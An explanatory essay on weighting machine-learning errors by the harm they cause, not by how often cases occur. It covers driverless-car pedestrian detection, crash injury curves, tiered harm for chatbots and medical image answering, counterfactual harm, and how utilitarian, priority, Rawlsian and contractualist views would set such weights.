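# Weighting model errors by who bears the harm rather than by frequency in the data

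## How a model's errors come to count equally

Harm weighting means counting some of a machine-learning model's errors more heavily than others because of what those errors do to people. Most developers instead train and grade a model by adding up its mistakes and dividing by the number of cases, so overlooking a pedestrian adds exactly as much to the total as overlooking a car. This matters most where the same mistake harms some people more than others. A self-driving car that fails to detect another car at low speed will usually cause only vehicle damage, but the same failure with a pedestrian can kill. A chatbot reply that would not bother most users may be dangerous to someone in a suicidal crisis.

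A harm weight is a number that multiplies an error to reflect how much it harms the person affected. The case for using harm weights begins with how errors are totaled without them.

### Averages and shares

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers in small steps until its predictions come closer to the right answers. *Linear regression*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, defines loss as a number that describes how wrong the predictions are. If a model predicts that a car will travel 23.1 miles on a gallon and the car actually travels 24, the squared loss is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The course recommends averaging the loss over all the examples in the training set, which may number in the millions. This is sensible for most purposes, because an average does not grow with the size of the dataset and it estimates how wrong the model will be on new cases, provided they resemble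 the old ones.

Averaging also gives common cases more influence over the result. Suppose 95% of the examples are cars and 5% are pedestrians. The average loss is then 0.95 times the loss on cars plus 0.05 times the loss on pedestrians, so a one-point improvement on cars lowers the average as much as a nineteen-point improvement on pedestrians. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the same decomposition for software that marks school science tests, and shows that it carries over to the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. High-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the data. The software learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils, and it tended to mark English learners down even when they knew the science.

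A group that makes up a small share of the data is not always served badly. Cases with a large loss influence training more than their numbers suggest, particularly when the loss is squared, and the shares hardly matter when one model can serve everybody well. How often they do matter is an empirical question. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, trained models on the ordinary average loss and compared overall accuracy with accuracy for the worst-served group. On chest X-rays the figures were 88.6% and 41.7%. On a registry of heart patients they were 95.1% and 93.3%, so a high average sometimes does reflect good accuracy for every group. Their method, which gives more weight to examples that the first model handled badly, raised accuracy for the worst X-ray group to 75.3% but lowered the average to 79.6%. A developer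 who looks only at the average has no reason to accept that substantial drop.

### Misses, false alarms and a less accurate model that does less harm

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, has the same weakness as the average loss. In an extreme example from Google's course, only 1% of cases are positive, so a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless. Counting the two kinds of mistake separately exposes the problem. A false negative is missing something that is there, and a false positive is reporting something that is not. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, which is zero for the model that always answers "no". Precision is the share of reported cases that are real. Improving one tends to worsen the other, since a system that reports pedestrians on weaker evidence will find more real ones but also raise more false alarms.

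Now take a street scene, or a batch of them, with 1,000 objects: 950 cars and 50 pedestrians. Two detection models each miss some.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars missed | 10 | 28 |
| Pedestrians missed | 10 | 2 |
| Error rate | 2% | 3% |
| Recall on cars | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| Recall on pedestrians | 80% | 96% |
| Harm score if a missed pedestrian counts 10 | 110 | 48 |

Model A is more accurate than model B, but it misses one pedestrian in five. If a missed pedestrian does ten times the harm of a missed car, A's total harm is 10 + 100 = 110 and B's is 28 + 20 = 48. B does less harm at any pedestrian weight above 2.25, so people who disagree widely about the right weight can still agree on the model. A developer can't avoid choosing a weight by leaving weights out, because that amounts to setting the pedestrian weight to 1.

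The score above counts only misses, and false alarms could erase B's advantage. Suppose B found its 48 pedestrians by reporting 80, a precision of 60%. Each of the 32 false alarms might make the car brake sharply and put its passengers at risk from the vehicle behind. At a harm of 2 each, they would add 64 to B's score and bring it to 112, level with A or slightly worse, assuming A raises no false alarms.

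Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, ran an early experiment of this kind on images of handwritten digits. They made one digit rare, at about one image in a hundred, and treated it as a disease, with a miss costing $2,000 and a false alarm $100. Networks trained with an ordinary loss made errors on 0.37% of the test images. Networks trained with the two costs in the loss made errors on 0.91%, because false alarms rose from about 13 to 127 while misses fell from about 45 to 16. The cost per image dropped from $5.78 to $2.81. Ho and Wookey invented the dollar figures and evaluated the networks by the same costs used in training, so the result is not evidence about real medicine. It does confirm that training can reduce harm at the expense of accuracy when someone specifies the cost of each kind of error.

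### Rarity, severity and moral priority

Pedestrians in the example are both rare and easily hurt, and engineers have long given them extra weight for being rare. A frequency weight is a multiplier that corrects for how few examples a class has, whatever harm its errors do. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) gives the standard version for two classes, which divides the total number of examples by twice the number in the class. For 950 cars and 50 pedestrians, the weights are about 0.53 and 10, so a pedestrian counts 19 times as much as a car. This weighting also favours Model B, so anyone looking only at the outcome might mistakenly conclude that correcting for rarity also accounts for harm.

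Adding 50 parked, empty trailers to the scene breaks the agreement. There are as many trailers as pedestrians, so a frequency weight gives them the same multiplier of 19. Take two more models, C and D, that each miss 28 cars. Model C also misses 2 pedestrians and 10 trailers, and Model D misses 8 pedestrians and 2 trailers. With frequency weights C scores 256 and D scores 218, so D looks better. If a missed trailer instead does the same harm as a missed car, and a missed pedestrian ten times as much, C scores 58 and D scores 110. The frequency weight has picked the model that overlooks four times as many people. (Hitting a trailer at speed could certainly injure the people in the car. But how badly is something to estimate, and the number of trailers in the data is no guide to it.)

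Weighting classes by inverse frequency can give odd results on real datasets. *NuScenes Dataset* describes driving data recorded in Boston and Singapore, with labels for 493,322 cars, 208,240 adult pedestrians, 24,860 trailers, 2,066 children and 49 ambulances. With these weights, an error on a trailer would count about 8 times as much as one on an adult pedestrian, an error on a child about 100 times as much as one on an adult, and an error on an ambulance about 42 times as much as one on a child. There may be good arguments for giving children extra weight, but label counts don't justify a factor of 100.

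Frequency weights are still useful, because a model needs enough signal from a rare class to learn it, but they do not measure harm. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) separates balancing weights from cost weights and notes that standard rebalancing assumes a relation between them that does not hold in general. In the street scene, cars are 19 times as common as pedestrians, so the frequency weight would match the harm only if missing a pedestrian were also 19 times as bad as missing a car. Weighting by difficulty has a similar problem. Focal loss, a widely used training loss, gives more weight to examples the model finds hard. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) observes that, on medical images, focal loss penalises calling a hard benign case malignant exactly as much as calling a hard malignant case benign, though only the second error leaves a cancer untreated.

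A harm weight should first reflect severity, which is how badly a person would be hurt if the error led to an accident or other bad outcome. Severity is a matter of fact, even when it is uncertain, and injury data can help estimate it. A harm weight may also include a priority weight, an extra multiplier given on moral grounds to people who are worse off or unfairly exposed. If a passenger and a cyclist would each suffer the same broken leg, the severity is equal. Someone who thinks the cyclist's leg should count double, because the cyclist never agreed to share the road with a driverless car, is applying a priority weight of 2.

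The pedestrian weight of 10 could therefore be a severity ratio of 10 with no priority added, or a severity ratio of 5 doubled to give pedestrians priority. Training would be identical in both cases, but the grounds for objecting would differ. Crash statistics could show that the severity ratio is wrong, whereas the doubling depends on a moral argument. Developers seldom state the two parts separately. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025), early cost-sensitive methods typically took their class costs from experience or domain expertise. Costs set this way can easily combine rarity, severity and moral priority in one unexplained number.

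### A pedestrian weight of three

In cooperative perception, connected vehicles and roadside units pool their laser scans so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Kyem, Asamoah and Aboah (2026), in *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception*, multiplied the classification part of their training loss by 1 for cars, 3 for pedestrians and 1.5 for trucks. They present the weights as a correction for class imbalance, inspired by a formula that gives rarer classes larger weights.

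Rarity does not explain these weights well. *V2X-Real* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, names pedestrians and cars as its dominant objects, so weights based only on rarity should be highest for trucks. The pedestrian weight of 3 therefore reflects something besides rarity. The reason may be difficulty, since a pedestrian returns few laser points even at close range, or concern for safety, which Kyem and colleagues invoke when they defend a small loss of accuracy on cars in exchange for better pedestrian detection. Their paper does not separate these reasons, so a reader cannot tell what kind of evidence would support a weight of 2 or 30 instead.

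The weights did not reliably improve pedestrian detection either. Kyem and colleagues report average precision, a score out of 100 that summarises precision and recall over many settings of the detector. When only vehicles shared data, adding the weights lowered the score for pedestrians from 13.2 to 12.9, for cars from 58.7 to 56.4 and for trucks from 40.9 to 38.0. When only roadside units shared data, pedestrian scores rose at every distance (from 18.8 to 22.0 at 30 to 60 metres, for example), but the score for cars beyond 60 metres fell from 26.7 to 2.4. The team trained each model once, so the 0.3-point drop for pedestrians may be chance. Still, a threefold penalty for misclassifying pedestrians does not guarantee that a detector will find more of them. A heavier penalty cannot add information when the sensor returns only a few points from a person's body.

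### Who is vulnerable, and who benefits

Vulnerable road users are people without a vehicle body around them. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (Brown, Berrio Perez and colleagues, 2025) includes pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, e-scooter riders and people using wheelchairs or other mobility aids in this group. They account for more than half of the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads each year. The paper's colour training images contain 817,058 labelled cars, 129,825 pedestrians, 16,414 cyclists, 4,839 motorcycles and 41 scooters, so vulnerable road users make up about 15% of the labelled traffic. The comparison is rough, because the deaths are worldwide and the images come from three public datasets, but it gives a sense of how much frequency in the data can differ from frequency of harm.

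For chatbots, the corresponding group is at-risk users, who are more likely than most to be harmed by a bad reply, for example because they are young or in a mental-health crisis. They are harder to identify than cyclists, who can be seen on camera to have no car around them, because a chatbot often has only the conversation to go on and a person's risk can change from one day to the next.

In both settings, the person who benefits from the system is often not the person it harms. Passengers get the ride and the operator gets the fare, while the pedestrian at the crossing bears part of the risk and gets neither. An at-risk chatbot user may benefit from the chatbot on other days, but an agreeable, unguarded style mainly benefits the company and the majority of customers who like it, while its worst harms fall on a few. Making the chatbot more cautious shifts some of the burden to the many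 people who ask an ordinary question about medication and receive a crisis hotline number.

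## Estimating how badly each person would be hurt

To multiply an error by its severity, researchers first have to express the possible injury as a number. For road crashes, engineers work out how violently a collision would jolt each person, then check how often people in similar past crashes died or were seriously injured. Researchers can't use physics this way for a dangerous chatbot reply or a wrong answer about a medical scan, so they sort those errors into rough grades of harm.

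### From speed change to injury

The usual measure of a crash's violence is delta-V, the change in a road user's velocity between the moment before the collision and the moment after. It has been the traditional yardstick since the 1970s, according to *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019), and it rests on the assumption that larger changes bring worse injuries. Suppose two road users have masses m₁ and m₂ and speeds v₁ and v₂, with an angle α between their directions of travel. The change for road user 1 is then

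Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

The square root is the relative speed of the two. The fraction in front divides that speed between them, with the larger share going to the lighter one, on the assumption that they move off together after the impact. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 × 50, or about 48 km/h, and the car's by 75/1,575 × 50, or about 2 km/h. If the same car hits a stationary car of equal mass, each car's velocity changes by 25 km/h.

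In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise software that plans a car's path as if a collision were equally risky for both parties. The pedestrian example shows how wrong that can be, and the real gap is even larger because the people in the car also have seat belts and a crumple zone.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, convert the speed change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

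H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which stays near 0 for gentle impacts, climbs steeply through the middle and levels off near 1. The constant c₁ sets how fast harm rises with speed change, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle involved in the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues, who built the formulas for a path planner in Munich, estimated the constants from a US government sample of police-reported crashes. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, so the same speed change can produce a different score for each. The score is the estimated probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or worse on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades people by their worst injury. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*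 (2025) reuses both formulas in a later driving system.

*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) uses German crash data to estimate the probability of severe or fatal injury. At an impact speed of 60 km/h, it is almost 80% on the curve that appears to be for cyclists. For a car, it is about 30% when the impact is to the driver's cabin and under 20% when it is to the front or back. Severity alone would therefore justify counting the cyclist roughly three or four times as much as the car at that speed, well below the 10 in the street-scene example. The ratio will differ at other speeds, so any single weight for a whole class of road users is an average over fast and slow crashes.

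The speed-change formula also omits some of what makes a car dangerous to pedestrians. Using Belgian crash records, Nuyttens, Lequeux and Martensen (2022) found in *Injury severity of vulnerable road users hit by a car* that mass was the vehicle characteristic most strongly related to whether a vulnerable road user died. The formula would predict little added danger from a heavier car, because doubling the car's mass to 3,000 kg raises the pedestrian's speed change by only about 1 km/h.

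Part of the explanation may be that heavy vehicles tend to be tall. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes and measured the height of each vehicle's hood at its front edge. A pedestrian's chance of serious injury was 29% at the median car's hood height (75 cm) and 60% at the median pickup truck's (109 cm). A tall front strikes the torso and tends to throw the person forward, into the path of the vehicle. At 24 km/h the risks were nearly equal, at 9.4% for the car and 10.8% for the pickup.

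Crash records make every impact look more dangerous than it is, because people seldom report a collision that hurt nobody. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by reweighting their cases to match national figures. Even so, their US curves reach a given injury risk at speeds 20–40% lower than recent German ones. The US and German curves roughly agree for vehicles of ordinary car height, but a developer who uses a German curve for American streets full of pickups will set the pedestrian weight too low.

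### Should the estimate include age?

Older people die in crashes that younger people survive. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, a paper proposing a safety score for driving perception, quote a model by Saadé and colleagues that makes this explicit. For a pedestrian of age A and a vehicle at speed V, the probability of death is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(−8.0941 + 0.0012V² + 0.0525A))

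The paper gives no units for V, but French data show that it must be in kilometres per hour. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) reports that the risk of death rises sixfold between 30 and 50 km/h. Over that range, the Saadé model has the risk for a 30-year-old rising 6.7-fold if V is in km/h, but by only 16% if V is in metres per second. With V in km/h, a speed of 50 km/h adds 0.0012 × 2,500 = 3.0 to the exponent, and the model gives a 3% risk of death for a 30-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. With V in metres per second, the same speed adds only 0.23, and the 80-year-old's risk drops to 2.5%.

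Monfort and Mueller's published formulas allow a comparison at the same impact speed of 50 km/h, with hood height and sex held at their averages.

| | Age 30 | Age 80 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Saadé model | 3% | 29% | 10 |
| Death, Monfort and Mueller | 6% | 22% | 3.7 |
| Serious injury or death, Saadé model | 75% | 93% | 1.2 |
| Serious injury or death, Monfort and Mueller | 46% | 78% | 1.7 |

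Age strongly affects the risk of death but only modestly affects the risk of serious injury, since a car at 50 km/h injures most people badly whatever their age. The size of the effect on deaths is uncertain because the American study covered only 202 crashes. Its estimate was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to roughly a thirtyfold difference in the odds of death across a 50-year age gap.

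The Saadé model adds the same amount for every year of age, so at 50 km/h it gives a five-year-old a 0.8% risk of death, less than a third of the 30-year-old's. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues studied 3,112 German pedestrians and found that children had a higher risk of injury than young adults. The two results do not strictly conflict, because one concerns death and the other injury, but the formula should be checked against data on children before anyone uses it to set a weight for them.

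Several designers of driving systems leave out age even though they know it matters. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age, gender and quality of life, citing ethics committees and the law in many countries. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) describes a system that steers toward whichever collision would injure people least. The paper lists age among the factors that determine a pedestrian's injuries, but holds it fixed "to simplify the modelling and ethical considerations".

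A designer who leaves age out of the estimate is still assuming some age. Pickering and Burnham plot the fatality curve for a 40-year-old. In the Saadé model, a 40-year-old's risk of death at 50 km/h is about 5%, so a system that treated everyone as 40 would understate an 80-year-old's risk by a factor of six.

There are still good reasons for the exclusion. A car would have to guess ages from camera images, and it would sometimes guess wrong. If it had to choose between hitting two people, it would also steer toward the one more likely to survive. Healthy young adults would therefore bear extra risk, as would cyclists wearing helmets if the car applied the same reasoning to them.

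These objections are strong against sorting individuals by age as the car encounters them, but they barely apply to using age to set one weight for all pedestrians. Suppose half the people on a crossing are 30 and half are 80. Their average risk of death at 50 km/h in the Saadé model is 16%, but the model gives 10% for a 55-year-old, the average age on the crossing. A developer can use the 16% for everyone, so the car never has to estimate anyone's age. This seems to serve the purpose of the exclusion without assuming that all pedestrians are middle-aged.

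Some people would also give less weight to an older person's death because fewer years of life are lost, but that is a moral judgment and not part of severity.

### Grading harm where there is no crash

No curve relates a chatbot's wording to the injury that follows, so people commonly sort errors into ordinal tiers, such as low, moderate and high harm, and assign each tier a number. The tiers only rank errors by severity, so the numbers add an assumption about how much worse one tier is than another. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, one high-harm error counts as much as nine low-harm ones, while with weights of 1, 2 and 4 it counts as much as four.

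Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested what such weights do to AI models that answer questions about medical images. A hospital might accept an answer without review whenever the model's confidence is above some threshold. The useful measure is coverage, the share of the work it can accept while keeping the error rate among accepted answers to, say, 20%. Harm weights can change that error rate greatly. If a hospital accepts nine correct low-harm answers and one wrong high-harm answer, the ordinary error rate is 10%. If each low-harm answer has a weight of 1 and the high-harm answer has a weight of 9, the weighted error rate is 9/18, or 50%.

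The team sorted 41 types of question into three tiers. Diagnosing a disease was in the high tier, and grading image quality was in the low tier. On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, the best confidence method covered 34.6% of the work when all errors counted equally. Coverage fell to 24.6% when the tiers were weighted 1, 2 and 4, and to 19.9% when they were weighted 1, 3 and 9. On GMAI-MMBench, a broader set of clinical images, the best coverage rose slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4%.

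The difference comes from which questions the models answered well. On SLAKE they answered 79% of low-harm questions correctly but only 43% of high-harm ones, so weighting by harm lowered their score. On GMAI-MMBench they answered 38% of low-harm questions and 50% of high-harm ones correctly, so weighting raised it. A developer therefore can't predict from the weights alone whether a harm-weighted score will be higher or lower than an unweighted one.

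These coverage figures are upper limits, because the team chose each threshold after seeing all the answers. A language model drafted the tiers and the team reviewed them, but no clinician did. If a doctor moved a few question types to different tiers, the percentages might change considerably. The ranking of the confidence methods barely changed under any of the three sets of weights, so a hospital could choose a method before settling the tiers, but it would need to settle them before deciding how many answers to leave unchecked.

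### Worse off than what?

Curves and tiers both grade outcomes, but an error harms a person only if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as how much better off the person would have been if the system had taken some default action, or zero if the default would have been no better.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a system that considers only outcomes rates them equally. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because it kills them when they would have recovered untreated. The researchers multiply the expected harm by a "harm aversion" number and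 subtract the result from the expected benefit to the patient. At a harm aversion of 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare each of the same two treatments with every available alternative and take a cured patient as the default. By this measure, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on Treatment 2, and Treatment 2 harms all 20% who die on it. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, which makes neglect look better than Treatment 2.

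The objection is decisive against minimising harm alone, but weaker against the rule that Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts the lives saved. Under that rule, giving no treatment scores 0.5 and giving Treatment 2 scores 0.8 minus a tenth of the harm aversion, so the rule favours giving no treatment only if the harm aversion is above 3. Richens and colleagues also allow other defaults, such as standard clinical practice.

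The choice of baseline matters just as much on the road. Suppose a driverless car notices an 80-year-old pedestrian late and hits her at 30 km/h, where a typical human driver would have hit her at 40 km/h. Her risk of death in the Saadé model is about 6% instead of 12%. The car has helped rather than harmed her if the baseline is the human driver, but if the baseline is the same car detecting her on time and stopping, the late detection has exposed her to a 6% risk of death.

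Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers helps decide whether the car should be on the road at all. To weight an error, it is better to compare the system with the same system without the error, since training is supposed to remove that difference. This comparison can also lower an error's weight. If a chatbot answers a suicidal user badly, and a good answer would have prevented the death only one time in ten, the expected harm of the bad answer is a tenth of a death.

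### Many small harms against one large one

Once each person's harm has a number, the numbers can be added up. Beckers and colleagues show that a sensible baseline already prevents one well-known problem with adding, which is that it can justify killing a healthy passer-by to give his organs to five dying patients, because this saves four lives on balance. If the default is that everyone stays in their present state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

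Adding up harms still has an awkward consequence, which an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross illustrates. Most people think one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches, or any other number of them. But if a headache does any harm, enough headaches outweigh the death when harms are simply added. Norcross adds that people accept a one-in-a-million risk of dying when they drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. If five million people make that trip, about five of them can be expected to die.

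Beckers and colleagues reply that people distort small probabilities, treating the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerating an unfamiliar one, such as a poisonous gas, even when the two are equally likely to kill. They propose applying the same distortion when calculating harm. In one of their examples, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip, but customers prefer the faster car. Setting the tiny probabilities to zero makes the calculation match the customers' preference.

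That is a poor way to set harm weights, though it may describe how people think. Over a billion trips, the faster car in the example would cause about 500 more fatal crashes, and the calculation would include none of them. Harm weighting is meant to account for rare, severe harm. Beckers and colleagues themselves mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that more people died as a result.

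Their other proposal keeps the sum but adds a penalty when harm is concentrated. If a policy harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the total is the same whether those people are selected at random or all come from one poor neighbourhood, but most people would object far more to the latter. The penalty applies whenever the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that avoids it ranks above any policy that incurs it. Whoever builds the model has to choose the groups, the margin and the size of the penalty.

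## Moral reasons for giving some people's harm extra weight

With good severity estimates, the simplest approach is to count equal injuries equally, whoever suffers them. A developer who thinks other facts also matter, such as how badly off the injured person already was or whether she had any say in the risk, can add a priority weight. Philosophers have debated such additions for decades, usually in cases about money, medicine or rescue, and their theories disagree about how a driverless car should brake.

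### Three ways to brake

Suppose a company can set its cars to brake for a possible pedestrian at one of three levels of caution. Braking on weaker evidence saves pedestrians but exposes passengers to more collisions from behind. The city has 100,000 regular passengers and 100,000 pedestrians who never ride. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries per year in each group. The injuries are all equally severe, so severity gives no reason to count one more than another.

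| | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total | Sum of squares | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 1 | 6 | 7 | 37 | 6 |
| Early braking | 3 | 5 | 8 | 34 | 5 |
| Hair-trigger braking | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 40.5 | 4.5 |

Late braking has the lowest total risk. Early braking has the lowest sum of squared risks, because squaring gives high risks disproportionately more weight than low ones. Hair-trigger braking is best for whichever group is in more danger.

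A developer who multiplies every pedestrian injury by a fixed priority weight will choose late braking if the weight is below 2, early braking if it is between 2 and 3, and hair-trigger braking if it is above 3. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 2.5 therefore changes the policy, while raising it from 4 to 40 doesn't.

Unlike a fixed weight, squaring gives less extra weight as the risks become more equal. Under late braking, a small cut in pedestrian risk counts six times as much as the same cut in passenger risk, while under hair-trigger braking the two count the same. A fixed weight would keep favouring pedestrians even after they had become safer than passengers.

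### Equal weight for equal harm

Utilitarians would choose late braking. Parfit (1995) explains in *Equality or Priority?* that, on their view, only the size of the benefits matters, so the best policy is the one with the greatest sum of benefits. They can accept any harm weight that reflects severity, but not an added priority weight.

Utilitarians can favour disadvantaged people because the same injury can harm them more. A broken leg may cost a delivery rider two months' income and an office worker nothing. Parfit makes the same point about resources, which usually benefit people more when they have less. A developer can count these differences as part of a harm's severity, but one who then adds a priority weight for poverty should check that it doesn't count the same loss twice.

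Late braking, the utilitarian choice, also looks better if people alternate between riding and walking. If all 200,000 residents divided their time equally between the two, each would bear an equal share of seven injuries a year under late braking, eight under early braking or nine under hair-trigger braking, so everybody would want late braking. The objection to it depends on some people walking past these cars for years without ever riding in one.

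### Priority for people who are worse off

Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child special treatment, but moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child considerably more. Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent, even though the benefit is smaller. Parfit calls the principle behind this the priority view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

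Parfit also gives figures for such a choice. In one outcome A is at 20 and B at 10, and in the other A is at 25 and B at 9. Utilitarians prefer the second, because its total is 34 rather than 30. To prefer the first, someone has to count one unit for B as more than five units for A. The priority view doesn't settle whether that is too much, and Parfit concedes that people must use their judgement. This is a serious gap for a developer who needs a number. Squaring, for example, is a convenient way to make high risks count for more, but the priority view gives no reason to choose it over other ways.

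"Worse off" here means at a low level, whatever level other people are at. Parfit compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. The priority view therefore differs from the belief that inequality is bad in itself, which faces what Parfit calls the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help no blind person. Some philosophers accept that conclusion but add that other values outweigh the improvement. The priority view avoids the conclusion because, on that view, making a well-off person worse off is only a loss.

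The levelling-down objection has practical force in machine learning. Replacing early braking with a policy that injures five people in each group would close the gap, but it would injure two more passengers a year and help nobody. The sum of squares would rise from 34 to 50, while a measure of the gap would show perfect fairness. The class weights that Kyem and colleagues tried had a similar effect when only vehicles shared data. They narrowed the gap between cars and pedestrians by two points but made detection of both worse. The objection is therefore a good argument against using the gap as a target, but it doesn't count against a priority weight.

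A harder problem is deciding who is worse off. Parfit distinguishes people whose lives as a whole go worse, people who are worse off at the moment, and people with the most urgent needs. A banker walking to lunch may be better off in the first two ways than a nurse riding past in a taxi, even though the banker's risk of injury is higher. Squaring the risks therefore gives priority to people in more danger, which is related to Parfit's view but not the same. Chatbot users in a suicidal crisis fit his view much better, because they are badly off at that moment by almost any standard.

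The choice of standard matters even more for fatal injuries. Someone who dies at 30 has had far less life than someone who dies at 80, so a standard based on whole lives would give more weight to the young. But older people tend to be injured more severely in road crashes, so weighting by severity would give more weight to them.

### Protecting the worst-placed group

Braking at the slightest sign of a pedestrian follows from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) relates this rule to his difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He distinguishes the two because maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, while the difference principle is a principle of justice for a society's basic institutions. The least advantaged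 are the social class with the poorest prospects in life, such as unskilled workers, and pedestrians are not such a class.

Utilitarian, priority and maximin rules lie on one scale. A developer can raise each group's risk to a power before adding the results, and a higher power gives more weight to the group at greater risk. A power of 1 gives the utilitarian sum, under which late braking is best. Early braking is best at whole-number powers from 2 to 6, and hair-trigger braking is best from 7 upwards. In this example, only extreme priority for the worse-placed group leads to the same choice as maximin.

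Rawls accepts that maximin is usually a poor guide, and he names three conditions that make it plausible. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the person choosing must care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and the other options must include outcomes that she could hardly accept. Braking policies fit these conditions poorly. Crash records give rough but usable probabilities, and passengers do care whether their risk is 1 or 4.5. A serious injury may well be unacceptable, but all three policies lead to some serious injuries. A new chatbot feature fits the conditions better if nobody yet knows how it affects suicidal users and most customers would barely miss it.

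Rawls also discusses the objection that, under the difference principle, a billion-dollar gain for the better off could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. The equivalent on the road is a choice between risks of 1 for passengers and 5.01 for pedestrians, and risks of 5 for both. Maximin favors the second, which causes 400 extra passenger injuries for each pedestrian injury it prevents. Rawls answers in part that his principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities, because in a society's basic institutions large gains for the better off will nearly always leave some way of helping the worst off. That answer doesn't help an engineer, because a detector has no similar tendency to spread its gains, and tuning it can produce trades almost this lopsided.

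One repair to maximin does apply here. When two options are equally good for the worst-off group, Rawls suggests choosing the one that is better for the next worst off. Early braking, at 3 and 5, is then better than the levelled-down policy of 5 and 5, which plain maximin would rate as equally good.

### What each person could object to

One objection to priority weights is that they treat people as unequal. If a pedestrian's broken leg counts double, a passenger may feel that hers counts for half. Arneson (2014) separates the idea that everyone has equal dignity and worth from the idea that a benefit is more valuable the worse off its recipient would be without it. Someone can believe both, just as a hospital can treat its sickest patients first without thinking less of the others. The extra weight also depends on a person's position on the road, so a passenger gains it when she gets out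 of the car. But a company could say the same about a rule that favours anyone who buys its premium subscription, so the passenger is still owed a reason for the difference that she could accept.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this demand the basis of a moral theory called contractualism. As Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, an act is wrong under this theory if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and objecting to a burden is unreasonable when every alternative would impose a much greater one on someone else. Ten million people therefore cannot add up their slight discomforts to justify killing one man.

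This restriction is hard to express as a harm weight. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) argues that a driver should let a rock slide destroy a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. In a weighted sum, enough cars will outweigh the arm, whatever finite weight it gets. But a complete ban on adding up harms goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's in which one person can live to 70 instead of 30, or she and a million others can each live to 35 instead of 30. The ban would favor giving her the 40 years because nobody else has a complaint as large as hers, yet that looks clearly wrong. Kauppinen's compromise is to add up only harms serious enough to compete with the gravest one at stake. For a self-driving car, this could mean leaving dented bumpers out of the sum whenever someone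 might lose a limb, while still counting every limb.

Contractualists disagree about whether people should object before or after the outcome is known. On the ex ante view, people object beforehand and discount an injury by how unlikely they are to suffer it. On the ex post view, they object as they would afterwards, so if someone will foreseeably lose an arm, that person has the full complaint of having lost an arm, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

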